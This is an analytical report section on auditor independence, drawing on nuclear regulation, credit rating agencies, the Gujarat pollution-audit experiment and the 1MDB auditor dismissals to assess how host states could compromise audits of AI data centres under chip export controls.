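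The Detroit reactor was a private project, but the Commission still withheld the panel's report because it wanted the industry to grow. A government can therefore suppress bad news about a facility it does not own. A host state that sold its stake in a data centre but kept AI central to its economic plans would still have a reason to do so.

President Ford signed the law that split the Atomic Energy Commission in October 1974. According to *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025), two agencies replaced it in January 1975, one for energy research and development and the other, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for safety. Officials responsible for getting reactors built no longer had the final say on whether those reactors were safe. The new regulator's own history describes its decisions as "less susceptible to being overridden by developmental priorities". An agency's account of itself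 may be favorable, but the claim is plausible because the regulator no longer had a legal duty to promote the industry.

The president appoints the members of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). In June 2025 Donald Trump dismissed one of them, Christopher Hanson, in a brief email that gave no reason. Washington Examiner's *Trump fires Democratic member of Nuclear Regulatory Commission* reports that no president had previously fired an NRC commissioner. A White House spokeswoman said that "all organizations are more effective when leaders are rowing in the same direction", according to Michigan Public's *President Trump fires a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025). Behr (2025), in *White House fires NRC commissioner*, wrote that the dismissal added to speculation that the White House would take a larger role in the safety regulation of new reactors, which Trump considers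 essential for powering AI.

A year later the Supreme Court weakened the legal barrier to such dismissals. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on 29 June 2026, it held that Congress cannot require the president to show cause before removing members of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer and competition law. National Law Review's *Supreme Court Rules That Independent Agency Commissioners Can Be Terminated* (2026) treats the ruling as applying to the nuclear regulator too. Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) is more cautious. It notes that the Court ruled on only one agency, but says the decision left similar protections "on precarious legal footing". Congress could still require a supermajority of commissioners to approve decisions, which would often give members from the minority party a veto.

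A foreign government that relied on such a regulator would have to consider how long the separation might last. It would also know less than domestic critics do. In 1956 the congressional committee had a legal right to be kept fully informed, but it learned of the panel's report only from a dissenting commissioner. A foreign export-control office has no comparable right to information from a host state's regulator.

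### Japan's nuclear regulator before Fukushima

Until 2012 Japan's nuclear safety regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, was part of the industry ministry, which promoted nuclear power. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, and the power loss led to severe damage in three reactor cores. The plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), was then an investor-owned utility, so in this case too the regulator's conflict of interest came from the ministry's promotion of nuclear power, not from state ownership.

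Japan's parliament set up an independent commission, which interviewed 1,167 people about the causes of the Fukushima nuclear accident. Its report, *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (2012), records that the regulator and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the site could cause a total loss of power. The regulator knew that TEPCO had not prepared for this. It had also let TEPCO delay reinforcing the plant against earthquakes, and by the time of the accident TEPCO had done none of the required work on the three damaged reactors. Better instruments would have made little difference, because the regulator already knew about these problems.

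The regulator's place in the ministry was probably only part of the cause. The commission blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO. Its chairman, Kiyoshi Kurokawa, also pointed to a reluctance in Japanese culture to question authority. Kurokawa and Ninomiya later described the accident as a case of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it supervises. An industry can capture an independent agency too, by knowing more than the agency does or by promising jobs to its staff.

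In September 2012 Japan replaced the agency with a separate Nuclear Regulation Authority, taking safety decisions away from the ministry that wanted reactors to run. A review team from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) later concluded that the new body had "demonstrated its independence and transparency", as World Nuclear News' *IAEA praises reform of Japan's nuclear regulator* reports.

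The separation did not immediately produce better inspections. The same team said that Japan still needed to strengthen inspections and staff competence, according to *IAEA: Japan nuclear regulation should improve skills, law* (2016). A Japanese regulator who assisted the team acknowledged that an IAEA mission had raised the inspection problem in 2007 and that Japan had never acted on it. A foreign relying party therefore has reason for caution even after a successful separation, because independent inspectors may still miss violations and foreign experts who notice weak inspections may be unable to make the host improve them.

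### Non-voting stakes and firewalls

A government can also partly distance itself from a company by holding shares without voting them. During the 2008–2009 financial crisis, the US Treasury took large stakes in banks that federal agencies supervised. *The Shareholder's Brake*, a July 2026 newsletter commentary by scenarica, says the Treasury made these stakes temporary and largely non-voting because a permanent government owner would be a compromised regulator. The terms limited the Treasury's power to run the banks and how long its money was at risk, but it still stood to lose money if a bank did badly while it held the stakes.

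Making a host state's shares non-voting gives an audit only limited protection. The state would still lose as much money from an unfavorable report, and it could still delay inspectors at the border. The US government's passive stake in Intel gives it the same kind of financial interest.

The commentary also argues that state stakes in banks are a poor guide to AI, because regulators and shareholders both want solvent banks, whereas an AI regulator may have to delay a profitable but dangerous product. This overstates the contrast, since a bank supervisor who forces a bank to admit its bad loans also hurts shareholders. But the conflict between supervision and profit is direct in a compute audit, where one adverse finding could halt chip deliveries.

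Proposals for the US government to own shares in AI developers led to a debate in 2026 about whether stronger barriers between the state's role as owner and its roles as regulator and buyer could work. Kalash (2026) argues in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* that they could. A ring-fenced public fund would hold the shares, and the ministries that regulate or buy AI would have no part in managing them. The fund would have limited or no voting rights, and any board seats would go to independent trustees with a narrow financial mandate. The company would get no immunity from safety, liability or competition law, and no preference in government purchasing. Kalash thinks a stake on these terms could make AI companies more accountable to the public.

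R Street, a Washington think tank that favours free markets, thinks governments will not stay passive owners. It cites France, which spent about $1.3 billion in 2015 to raise its stake in the carmaker Renault from 15 to almost 20 per cent. The extra shares let the government block a resolution that would have preserved one vote per share, and so protect its double votes. R Street also says the Trump administration used its special stake in US Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois.

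Both governments already had voting or veto rights, so neither case shows a strictly non-voting shareholder taking control. But the Renault case shows that a government can buy more influence, so firewalls need to limit new share purchases as well as votes.

The objection in the newsletter commentary is that a fund manager who does the job properly will still tell the government how much a safety decision would cost the fund. Kalash's rules could reduce that pressure by keeping the manager out of regulatory decisions, but ministers would still know what the fund owned. For an audit, the rules would also have to keep draft findings from the fund and any minister responsible for it.

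These rules mainly address how a government treats its own citizens and companies. A foreign relying party would still have to trust the host to enforce them, and may doubt that the host's officials would put an outsider's interests ahead of their country's. That doubt is greater when the same person has authority on both sides of the firewall. Sheikh Tahnoon, for example, holds posts in both the UAE government and G42, and moving G42's shares to another fund would not change that.

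### When state ownership helps an audit

Ownership also gives a government the power to obtain a facility's records. A private operator may refuse to show an auditor its customer files, citing confidentiality, and fight the request in court. A government that owns the whole company can usually order the managers to produce them, and a state fund that owns 40 per cent may be able to do the same through its board seats. Such an order could help an auditor trace the customer behind a reseller more than any instrument could.

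The government may also want violations found. A state that has invested in several data centres has good reason to catch a barred customer early, before a foreign government cuts off chips to all its facilities. It might run stricter internal checks than a private owner would, and so have fewer violations. The environmental evidence gives some reason to doubt this, since public water utilities have an obvious interest in safe water and still broke the rules more often than private ones. But a government whose AI plans depend on foreign chips faces a much larger penalty than a water utility does.

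A government may want to know about a violation but keep it from others. It can dismiss the reseller, fix the problem and send the supplier a clean report. Better compliance can make up for this secrecy if violations fall far enough. In the earlier example, a facility with a clean report from an honest auditor still had a 2.4 per cent chance of a violation. If the state suppressed half the findings, its stricter checks would have to cut violations from 20 per cent of facilities to about 4 per cent for its clean reports to be as reliable.

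The government's power as an owner to order disclosure most helps those who rely on the audit if the government uses it before the audit begins, when nobody knows what the auditor will find. The government could instruct the operator in writing to open its files to the auditor and let the auditor send findings directly to the supplier. If the government can cancel that instruction after seeing a draft report, the instruction gives the supplier little reason to trust the report more.

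## Who pays the auditor: credit ratings and a pollution-audit experiment

When an operator pays for its own audit, the auditor is examining its own customer. Credit rating agencies have the same arrangement. They grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. Since the 1970s, the borrower, or the bank that assembled the bond, has usually paid for the grade, and investors have relied on it without paying. This is known as issuer-pays. An auditor would be in the same position if a data centre paid for an audit that its chip supplier relied on.

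After American mortgage securities collapsed in 2007 and 2008, investigators obtained internal emails from the rating agencies that showed how fees had influenced ratings. The two largest agencies later acknowledged much of what they had done. Soon after the collapse, a randomised experiment in India tested whether pollution auditors reported more honestly once the factories they inspected stopped choosing and paying them.

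### How banks shopped for ratings

To sell mortgage debt, a bank pooled thousands of home loans, divided the income from the pool into layers called tranches, and sold securities in each. Holders of the top tranche were paid first and holders of the bottom tranche last, so the bottom tranche absorbed the early losses. The bank wanted as much of the pool as possible to carry the top credit rating, AAA. In a typical deal built on subprime loans, which go to borrowers with weak credit, 80 to 95 per cent of the pool was rated AAA.

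Some pension funds could not hold anything rated below "investment grade", and the capital that a bank had to keep in reserve depended partly on the ratings of its investments. Carl Levin, the senator who chaired an inquiry into the rating agencies, described these rules in *Opening Statement of Senator Carl Levin* (2010). Historically, AAA investments had an expected loss below 0.05 per cent, or less than $50,000 on $100 million.

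The purchase of a rating usually went as follows:

1. The bank showed its planned pool to several agencies, and each indicated how much of it would qualify for AAA.
2. The bank hired the agency, or the pair of agencies, whose answer suited it. The others earned little or nothing.
3. The chosen agency issued its ratings and collected its fee.
4. The bank came back with its next deal and remembered which agencies had been difficult.

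Suppose a bank is choosing between two agencies to rate a $1 billion pool of securities. One would rate 80 per cent of the pool AAA and the other 85 per cent, a difference of $50 million. If investors pay 3 per cent more for AAA securities, the bank gains $1.5 million by hiring the second agency. The stricter agency loses the deal without anyone offering a bribe, and its managers can work out that their stricter rating was the reason.

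Revenue at the three largest agencies rose from under $3 billion in 2002 to over $6 billion in 2007, mostly from rating complex products, according to Levin. Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) each rated about 10,000 mortgage securities over 2006 and 2007. Bankers argued with analysts, swapped in worse loans at the last minute and sometimes pushed to have an analyst removed. One S&P analyst complained that a new model would have been ready months earlier if the team had not needed to "massage" the figures for subprime and other risky loans so that S&P would not lose business to competitors.

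In another exchange, a Merrill Lynch banker agreed to a higher fee on the assumption that Moody's would help find "some middle ground with respect to the ratings". Moody's replied that its analysis was independent of its fees. The email shows that a customer tried to trade a higher fee for help with the ratings, but not that Moody's agreed. An outsider who saw only the final rating would not have known about the exchange.

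### The failed ratings and the settlements

When house prices stopped rising, borrowers could no longer refinance, and the ratings fell sharply. S&P downgraded more than 8,000 securities on a single day in January 2008. By April 2010, the agencies had cut to junk 93 per cent of the AAA subprime securities issued in 2006 and 91 per cent of those issued in 2007.

Some analysts had expected trouble. In early 2007 the Swiss bank UBS asked both agencies to rate a collateralised debt obligation, a product that repackages other securities. An S&P analyst told colleagues that the bank was not cooperating and that such deals were unlikely to perform. Both agencies still rated the product's top four tranches AAA that April, and downgraded the product six months later. An auditor that gave a clean opinion despite a similar warning from its own staff would come close to suppressing a finding.

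The US government sued S&P for $5 billion in February 2013, as DS News reported, and settled two years later for $1.375 billion, half of which went to 19 states and the District of Columbia. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and State Partners Secure $1.375 Billion Settlement with S&P* summarises the statement of facts that S&P agreed to. S&P executives acknowledged that they had timed the testing and release of model updates partly based on the likely effect on relations with issuers. Staff knew in 2007 that many of the loans behind securities it rated were delinquent and that losses were probable, yet the agency kept confirming positive ratings. The settlement contained no finding that S&P had broken the law, as Fortune (2015) noted.

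Moody's settled for nearly $864 million in January 2017. From 2004 it had used a more lenient AAA standard for some products than the one it published, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and State Partners Secure Nearly $864 Million Settlement With Moody's*. Many issuers knew about the change, but Moody's did not announce it to the market. Its leaders had also left the heads of its business units to resolve what they called the "dilemma" between the quality of ratings and the need to win business, so managers with revenue targets decided how strict to be.

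Under the settlement, Moody's promised to keep its analysts out of commercial discussions, have a separate group review changes to its methods, and stop tying certain employees' pay to the company's results. Its chief executive had to certify compliance for at least five years. Issuers continued to choose and pay the agency.

### Were the models simply wrong?

The agencies' defenders have a simpler explanation, that nobody had good data. Traditional 30-year mortgages defaulted at 1 to 2 per cent, but subprime and interest-only loans had become common only recently, so analysts had to guess how they would perform in a downturn. An honest analyst with a bad model would also have given AAA to securities that later failed.

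Missing data can explain many of the original grades, but not why the agencies didn't retest them once they had better models. In July 2006 S&P adopted a model that projected much higher defaults and required a 40 per cent larger cushion against losses for BBB subprime securities. It used the model for new ratings but did not retest the securities it had already rated, and Moody's made the same choice after strengthening its own model. Levin thought that retesting would probably have led to downgrades and angered issuers. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, the official US inquiry into the crisis, blamed flawed computer models, pressure from the firms that paid for ratings, the agencies' drive for market share, thin staffing and a lack of meaningful public oversight.

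A better test is to compare raters who had the same information but different incentives. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), the study of the Indian experiment, cites two such comparisons. In the first, Griffin and Tang (2011) found that the team that monitored existing ratings at one agency judged collateralised debt obligations more accurately than the team that dealt with customers. The gap between the two teams predicted later downgrades. Both teams worked for the same company, so a general shortage of data cannot explain the gap.

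Strobl and Xia (2011) compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) studied S&P's switch from charging investors to charging issuers in 1974. Before the switch, S&P rated corporate bonds lower on average than Moody's, which already charged issuers. Afterwards the difference disappeared, and S&P's ratings rose mainly on bonds that were likely to bring larger fees or had weaker credit.

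These last two studies concern corporate bonds, which analysts understood far better than subprime pools, so they cannot show how much of the 2008 failure came from fees. A higher grade is also not necessarily less accurate, because an issuer may show confidential information to an agency it pays. But that information would not obviously favour the customers with the largest fees. The combined evidence suggests that poor models produced many of the errors and that fees gave the agencies a reason not to correct them. A compute auditor would be similarly tempted not to correct a doubtful method, such as an estimate of how efficiently a cluster of chips ran.

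Charging investors has its own problems. Once a rating is public, any investor can use it for free, so few want to pay for it. An investor who already holds a bond may also dislike a downgrade as much as the issuer does.

### When the rated party is a government

A government can punish a rating agency without being its customer. In August 2011 S&P lowered the credit rating of the United States from AAA to AA+. When the Justice Department sued S&P over its mortgage ratings 18 months later, S&P accused it of retaliating for the downgrade. The NZ Herald pointed out that the government sued only S&P, although S&P's competitors had also given top grades to mortgage securities that failed.

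S&P withdrew its accusation of retaliation as part of the 2015 settlement, acknowledging that the many documents it had received from the government did not support the claim. The withdrawal is weaker evidence than a court's ruling would be, because a party paying to end a lawsuit has reasons to concede such a point. The Moody's settlement also counts against retaliation, since Moody's had left the United States at its top grade in 2011 and still had to pay. On balance, the claim looks unproven and rather doubtful.

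Even so, the case gives an auditor reason to worry. S&P's conduct before 2008 gave the government solid grounds to sue, and nobody outside the Justice Department could easily tell whether the downgrade had affected the choice of defendant. A host state could similarly use a compute auditor's questionable tax return or careless earlier report against it, without having to invent an offense.

Prosecutors in the southern Italian town of Trani went further and charged individuals. They accused several staff of S&P and Fitch, the third large agency, of market manipulation after the agencies issued warnings and downgrades on Italian debt in 2011 and 2012. A court acquitted the defendants in March 2017, after they had spent years facing possible prison sentences for their professional opinions. An engineer deciding whether to report a barred customer at a state-owned data centre might fear such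 a prosecution more than a lost fee.

Raters may also favour a government that has not threatened them. Fuchs and Gehring, in *The Home Bias in Sovereign Ratings*, examined nine agencies based in six countries. They found that agencies gave their home countries, and countries with close economic or cultural ties to home, better ratings than economic and political conditions would predict. Those conditions still explained most of the variation in ratings, so the bias had a smaller effect. The bias grew stronger after the financial crisis began.

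If auditors share this tendency, a firm from the host country would be a poor choice even if someone else paid it. A firm from a country whose banks had lent heavily to the data centre might have the same bias.

### The Gujarat experiment

Credit ratings can show that payment and leniency are correlated, but nobody has randomly assigned banks to different payment systems. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan did this with factories in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India.

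Since 1996 Gujarat's High Court had required plants with high pollution potential to commission a yearly audit. The plant chose and paid the auditor, who visited in three seasons, measured air and water pollution, and sent a report to the plant and the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The system already had safeguards. An audit team could take at most 15 plants a year, an audit firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports.

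The safeguards did not work. Plants said they paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile factory cost about 40,000. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees. At those prices, many auditors could not have taken all the required measurements. The regulator thought the reports were useless for enforcement and gave them only a formal review.

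The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. Using a lottery, Duflo and colleagues placed 233 plants under new rules in 2009 and 2010 and left 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

- **Random assignment.** The researchers drew an auditor for each plant, and the plant had to accept the result.
- **Fixed fees from a central pool.** The auditor received 45,000 rupees from money that the researchers had raised, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
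- **Back-checks.** Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- **Pay for accuracy.** In the second year, the half of auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit. The next quarter earned 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked some of the plants audited under the old rules. The auditors of those plants had no warning, and the results did not affect their pay. The researchers could then compare auditors' reports with a second team's measurements under both systems.

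#### Effects on false reports

The clearest evidence of fabrication came from readings of suspended particles in boiler smoke. Under the old rules, auditors reported 93 per cent of plants as within the legal limit, while the back-checks found 59 per cent above it. Auditors reported 73 per cent of plants at between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, but only 19 per cent of the back-checks fell in that range. Inventing a reading just under the limit takes no effort, and it attracts less attention than a very low one.

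The table combines the estimates for all pollutants. The last two rows are calculated from the first two, assuming that auditors rarely reported a clean reading as a violation.

| Measure | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to back-checks | 56% | 62% |
| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Violations that auditors reported as compliant | 65% | 14% |
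| "Compliant" readings that were really violations | 34% | 8% |

The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent. The earlier formula for clean reports implies that auditors under the old rules failed to report about two violations in three, because they suppressed some and never measured others. The two causes are hard to separate, because an auditor who expects to write "compliant" anyway has no reason to pay for a laboratory test.

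The same audit firms evidently measured honestly when the terms rewarded it, so the improvement did not come simply from better auditors moving to the better-paid work. Nine firms worked under both sets of rules in the first year and 15 in the second. Within the same firm, readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants under the new rules than at plants under the old ones.

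#### Effects on pollution

About six months after the last audits, an independent survey measured emissions at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules, a moderate reduction. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was small and not statistically significant.

The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could easily be chance. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts in pollution, probably because they expected honest reports to lead to penalties. The regulator ordered a closure or cut off utilities, or threatened to, in more than 70 per cent of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 per cent of cases where a reading exceeded it by less than 50 per cent.

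The average reduction is also sensitive to very high readings from a few plants under the old rules. When the researchers capped the top 1 per cent of readings, the estimate fell from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations. They believed the high readings were genuine because other samples from the same plants were also far above average.

They estimated the extra cost of the new system at about $1,300 per plant and the benefit from cleaner air and water at $7,300, but called these estimates far from definitive.

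#### Which part worked?

The researchers introduced the reforms as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each part contributed. They had too few plants to test each one separately, and they doubted that some parts would work alone. Without checks, auditors might keep a higher fee without doing more work. Without random assignment, auditors who were checked would still have a reason to seek a reputation for leniency. At the old fee, a randomly assigned auditor would be independent but wouldn't have enough money to test the samples.

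Two weaker pieces of evidence concern individual parts of the new rules. Under those rules, reported pollution fell through the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when auditors began to be paid for accuracy. Something else could have changed at the same time, though plants under the old rules showed no such jump. Auditors working under the old rules also reported more accurately after a surprise back-check at one of their plants, apparently because they realised another could follow.

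The experiment lasted only two years, and the researchers acknowledged that plants or auditors might have learned to collude with the colleges over a longer period. The new rules also did not significantly change the share of plants that filed no audit report in a given year, which was about 30 per cent, and honest auditors cannot help at plants that are not audited.

### Why rating reform stalled

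Proposals to change who selects rating agencies began soon after the crisis. In 2008 New York's attorney-general, Andrew Cuomo, reached an agreement with the agencies that required banks to pay for ratings upfront. An agency then lost less by giving an unwelcome first opinion, since it could earn something even if the bank went to a competitor, but the bank could still choose a different agency next time.

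The most ambitious proposal resembled the Gujarat lottery. In May 2010 the US Senate voted for an amendment by Senator Al Franken under which a board with an investor majority would have chosen the agency that gave each complex security its first rating. The issuer would still have paid the agency. In the final law, the Dodd-Frank Act, negotiators replaced the amendment with a requirement to study the idea. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, published the study in 2012 and held a public discussion in 2013, but did not set up the board.

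Opponents argued that investors might take an assigned rating for a government endorsement, and that agencies with guaranteed work would have less reason to improve. The second objection has some force, because a lottery that gives every agency an equal share of the work doesn't reward careful analysis. The Gujarat scheme added back-checks and pay for accuracy for this reason. Ratings are harder to check than pollution audits. A bond with a 1 per cent chance of default will probably be repaid even if the analyst did no work, so the SEC would have needed years of results to know whether an agency was good or had been lucky.

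A Senate panel made a related proposal in 2011, asking the SEC to rank agencies by the accuracy of their past ratings. Dodd-Frank authorised reforms of this kind, but Insurance Journal (2011) warned that they might never happen and observed that the law had done little about the underlying conflict of interest. In 2013 the European Union required issuers of certain repackaged securities to change agencies every four years. Gujarat's experience gives little reason for optimism about such rotation, since its auditors falsified readings even though they had to leave after three years.

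In 2013 Duflo and colleagues wrote that in every market they knew of, the audited party directly hired its auditor. The issuers who liked choosing their rating agency and the agencies that profited from that choice were best placed to resist a change. Investors would have gained from a change, but each had only a small share of the benefit and little reason to lobby for it.

### What carries over to compute audits

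Suppose an auditor earns $500,000 a year from a data centre and hopes to keep the work for eight years. If an adverse report carries a 50 per cent chance of losing the client, reporting a violation has an expected cost of $2 million. If concealing the violation carries a 5 per cent chance of exposure, the penalty would have to exceed $40 million to make concealment more expensive than reporting. Back-checks that raised the chance of exposure to 20 per cent would lower that threshold to $10 million. Random assignment and a pooled fee would remove the $2 million cost, because the data centre could neither dismiss the auditor nor withhold payment.

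A host state can offer an audit firm more work than one facility can. If the firm also earns $5 million a year from state-owned banks, airlines and ministries, the same 50 per cent risk of losing that income for eight years is an expected loss of $20 million, which pooling audit fees would not reduce. Gujarat's factories had no comparable power over their auditors. A compute audit scheme would therefore need to examine all of a firm's income from the host government. It might also have to pay for the legal defence of staff whom that government sued or prosecuted.

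Random assignment works best with many auditors and many facilities. Gujarat had hundreds of plants and 34 to 42 participating audit firms. Perhaps only a few firms could trace usage across 20,000 AI chips. A lottery among three firms that all want business from the host state would offer little protection.

Random back-checks are also weaker when there are few audits. Suppose a second team checks each report with a probability of 20 per cent. An auditor who falsifies ten reports has an 89 per cent chance of being caught at least once, but one who falsifies only the report that matters to the host government has a 20 per cent chance. With a few large data centres, checking every audit would make more sense.

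The second team would also need something stable to measure. A chip count should be the same ten days later, apart from recorded movements. A barred customer could leave the same afternoon, so to check users, the second team would have to rely on logs that the first team had copied and secured, or work at the same time as the first team. The Gujarat back-checkers could enter a factory unannounced with the regulator's support, but foreign engineers might not be able to do the same at a state-owned data centre.

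Paying auditors for accuracy needs the most adjustment, because barred customers may be rare, whereas pollution readings vary continuously and many plants were over the limit. If only one data centre in ten has a barred customer, an auditor who always reports "none" will agree with an honest back-check 90 per cent of the time and collect a bonus without inspecting anything. Planted tests could fix this. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical contract, proposed by Rahman (2012), in which an employer secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it. A chip supplier could arrange for a harmless test customer to rent computing time through a reseller under a false description, then pay the auditor extra for finding it. The host might regard this as espionage unless it had agreed to such tests in advance.

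All of these measures need money that the audited party does not control. The researchers in Gujarat raised the funds for the pool themselves, and the regulator that authorised the scheme did not own the factories. The host government would be the natural authority to run a pool for a co-owned data centre, but it has an interest in the result. It could fund the pool generously and still let the auditors know that next year's budget was uncertain. International inspectorates that depend on their members' contributions face a similar problem.

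A levy on chip sales would avoid much of this. Assuming a price of $30,000 per chip, a 0.5 per cent levy on 20,000 chips would raise $3 million, enough for six annual audits at $500,000 each. The manufacturer could collect the levy before shipment and pass it to an administrator outside both countries. Since the manufacturer also profits from a clean report, it should have no say in choosing the auditor. A host that objected could refuse to buy on those terms, or refuse to admit an auditor paid by a foreign fund. The supplier would at least notice a refusal, but it might never learn that an auditor had softened a report to keep a client.

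## Who appoints the auditor: state-owned companies

Paying for audits through a levy on chip sales would stop a data centre from withholding its auditor's fee, but the host state might still choose the auditor. Governments already influence the choice of auditor at the airlines, banks and oil companies they own. At 1MDB, a Malaysian state fund at the centre of a multibillion-dollar theft, two of the world's largest accounting firms approved five years of accounts and later withdrew their opinions on all of them.

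### Who audits a state-owned company

State-owned enterprises, companies that a government owns or controls, can have three kinds of auditor. Internal auditors work for the company and check its controls and records. An outside accounting firm, usually chosen by the board or the ministry that holds the shares, gives a yearly opinion on the accounts. The supreme audit institution, a country's auditor-general or court of audit, examines how the government uses public money and usually reports to parliament.

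Many state companies lack at least one of these. According to ICSI, India's professional body for company secretaries, only half of jurisdictions require all their state-owned enterprises to have an independent external audit. Another 15 per cent rely on the supreme audit institution for the yearly audit.

The main international standard is the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Guidelines on Corporate Governance of State-Owned Enterprises* (2024). The guidelines are not binding. They apply wherever a state controls a company, even with a minority of the shares, for example through a right to appoint most of the board. They would cover a sovereign fund with 40 per cent of a data centre if it had such a right, but not a passive 5 per cent stake. On audits, the OECD recommends that:

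- internal auditors report directly to the board and its audit committee, with full access to the company's records
- an outside firm audit the accounts every year, even if state auditors also inspect the company
- this firm be independent of both the management and large shareholders, including the state
- the company publish the firm's full report, and readers treat repeated qualified opinions, in which an auditor states reservations about the accounts, as a red flag

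The OECD also accepts that the state may "nominate, elect and even appoint" the outside audit firm where the law allows. Frankfurt School (2023), a German business school, complained that the OECD's draft gave no clear guidance on appointments. It quoted one passage that let the state appoint the auditor and another that required the auditor to be independent of the state.

The final text keeps both provisions and, to reconcile them, makes the auditor answer to an independent audit committee, made up of board members who oversee the audit. The OECD's definition of an independent member excludes civil servants and politicians. But the state, as the main shareholder, often chooses the board from which the committee comes, so a government that wanted a lenient auditor could start by choosing lenient directors.

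### The Lima and Mexico declarations

A supreme audit institution has legal powers that private firms lack, but it belongs to the same state that owns the company. INTOSAI, the international association of these institutions, has issued two declarations on how to protect them from the rest of the government. *The Lima Declaration* (2019), first adopted in 1977, contains the basic principles, and the *Mexico Declaration on SAI Independence* (2019), which dates from 2007, is more specific.

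| Protection | Lima | Mexico |
|---|---|---|
| Tenure | The constitution sets the procedure for removal | Long fixed terms, removal only by a process independent of the executive, and immunity from prosecution for normal work |
| Budget | A right to apply directly to the body that decides the national budget | No executive control over resources, and a right of appeal to the legislature |
| Access | All records on financial management, within set time limits | Timely, direct and free access to all necessary documents |
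| Publication | A published yearly report, and a right to report important findings sooner | Freedom to decide the content and timing of reports, and to publish them once formally delivered |

These are ideals, and INTOSAI acknowledges in the Lima Declaration that state institutions "cannot be absolutely independent" and in the Mexico Declaration that no audit institution met every provision.

An auditor-general with these powers could be useful at a co-owned data centre. The Lima Declaration covers subsidies and companies in which the government has a substantial share or a dominating influence. It specifically recommends auditing computer facilities, including their safeguards against misuse, and lets public auditors hire outside experts.

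But the auditor-general would report to the host's own parliament and would have to protect trade secrets, so a foreign chip supplier might learn very little. The OECD also cautions that supreme audit institutions monitor public money rather than a company's operations as a whole. Such an audit could miss sales to a barred customer who pays its bills, because the treasury loses no money on them. INTOSAI considers democracy and the rule of law essential for independent public auditing. The UAE and Saudi Arabia, two of the largest state investors in AI, are monarchies whose legislatures cannot overrule the ruler, so a right of appeal to the legislature would give an auditor there little protection.

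### How 1MDB replaced its auditors

Malaysia set up 1MDB (1Malaysia Development Berhad) in 2009 to finance infrastructure. It belonged to a holding company under the finance minister. Najib Razak was prime minister, finance minister, and chair of the fund's advisory board. A report to parliament, with findings from the national audit department (Jabatan Audit Negara), describes how the fund changed auditors.

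In 2010, 1MDB's first auditor, Ernst & Young, asked for proof that its client's joint venture with the oil company PetroSaudi owned the assets PetroSaudi was supposed to have contributed. 1MDB didn't have enough documents to show this. The questions displeased management, and that September the shareholder and board dismissed Ernst & Young before it had finished the first year's audit.

KPMG took over on 15 September and signed its report 19 days later. The accounts showed a profit of 425 million ringgit (about $135 million) because of a gain of 652 million ringgit from selling the joint-venture stake. State auditors later found that the gain belonged in the next year's accounts and that the fund would have reported a loss of 227 million ringgit without it. KPMG said nobody had given it the shareholders' resolution containing the later date. KPMG had also not confirmed that $1 billion of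 1MDB's money had reached the joint venture's account.

KPMG approved two more years of accounts. During the 2013 audit it asked for evidence that an investment in a Cayman Islands fund existed and was worth what 1MDB claimed, including the fund's accounts and confirmation from the bank. 1MDB's chief executive gave spoken assurances. In December KPMG decided to issue a qualified opinion. On 30 December 1MDB told KPMG to ask the fund's managers for the information, and the next day the shareholder ended KPMG's contract and appointed Deloitte. Deloitte gave clean opinions on the 2013 and 2014 accounts.

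1MDB told parliament that it had disagreed with KPMG over technical questions on which accountants can reasonably differ, and that the dispute was delaying the accounts. Deloitte had offered a more thorough audit, with about 15 partners, when 1MDB had just bought 15 power stations in five countries. The company also pointed out that it had replaced one of the four largest accounting firms with another. This explanation is partly credible, because valuing an investment requires judgement. But it doesn't explain why 1MDB could not produce the fund's accounts, and this was the second time in four years that the company had dismissed an auditor over evidence for an investment.

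The change of auditor followed much of the procedure that the OECD now recommends, so a foreign lender who checked only the procedure would have found little wrong. The board's risk and audit committee proposed the change, the new firm was large and qualified, and the resolution even described KPMG's removal as a "mutual agreement".

#### The withdrawn opinions

Deloitte told 1MDB in February 2016 that it intended to resign. In July the US Justice Department filed a court complaint to seize assets linked to the fund. The Edge Malaysia reported that Deloitte then withdrew its opinions on the 2013 and 2014 accounts, saying that the information in the complaint would have affected them. KPMG withdrew its three opinions in June 2018, after reading the Auditor-General's findings and other documents that 1MDB's former managers had withheld, according to The Sun's *KPMG tells 1MDB board 2010-2012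 audit reports 'unreliable'*.

The withheld documents only partly excuse the firms. KPMG took the job after 1MDB dismissed a competitor for asking questions, and Deloitte took it after 1MDB dismissed KPMG. Both later settled with Malaysia, Deloitte for $80 million in March 2021 and KPMG for 333 million ringgit, about the same amount, later that year.

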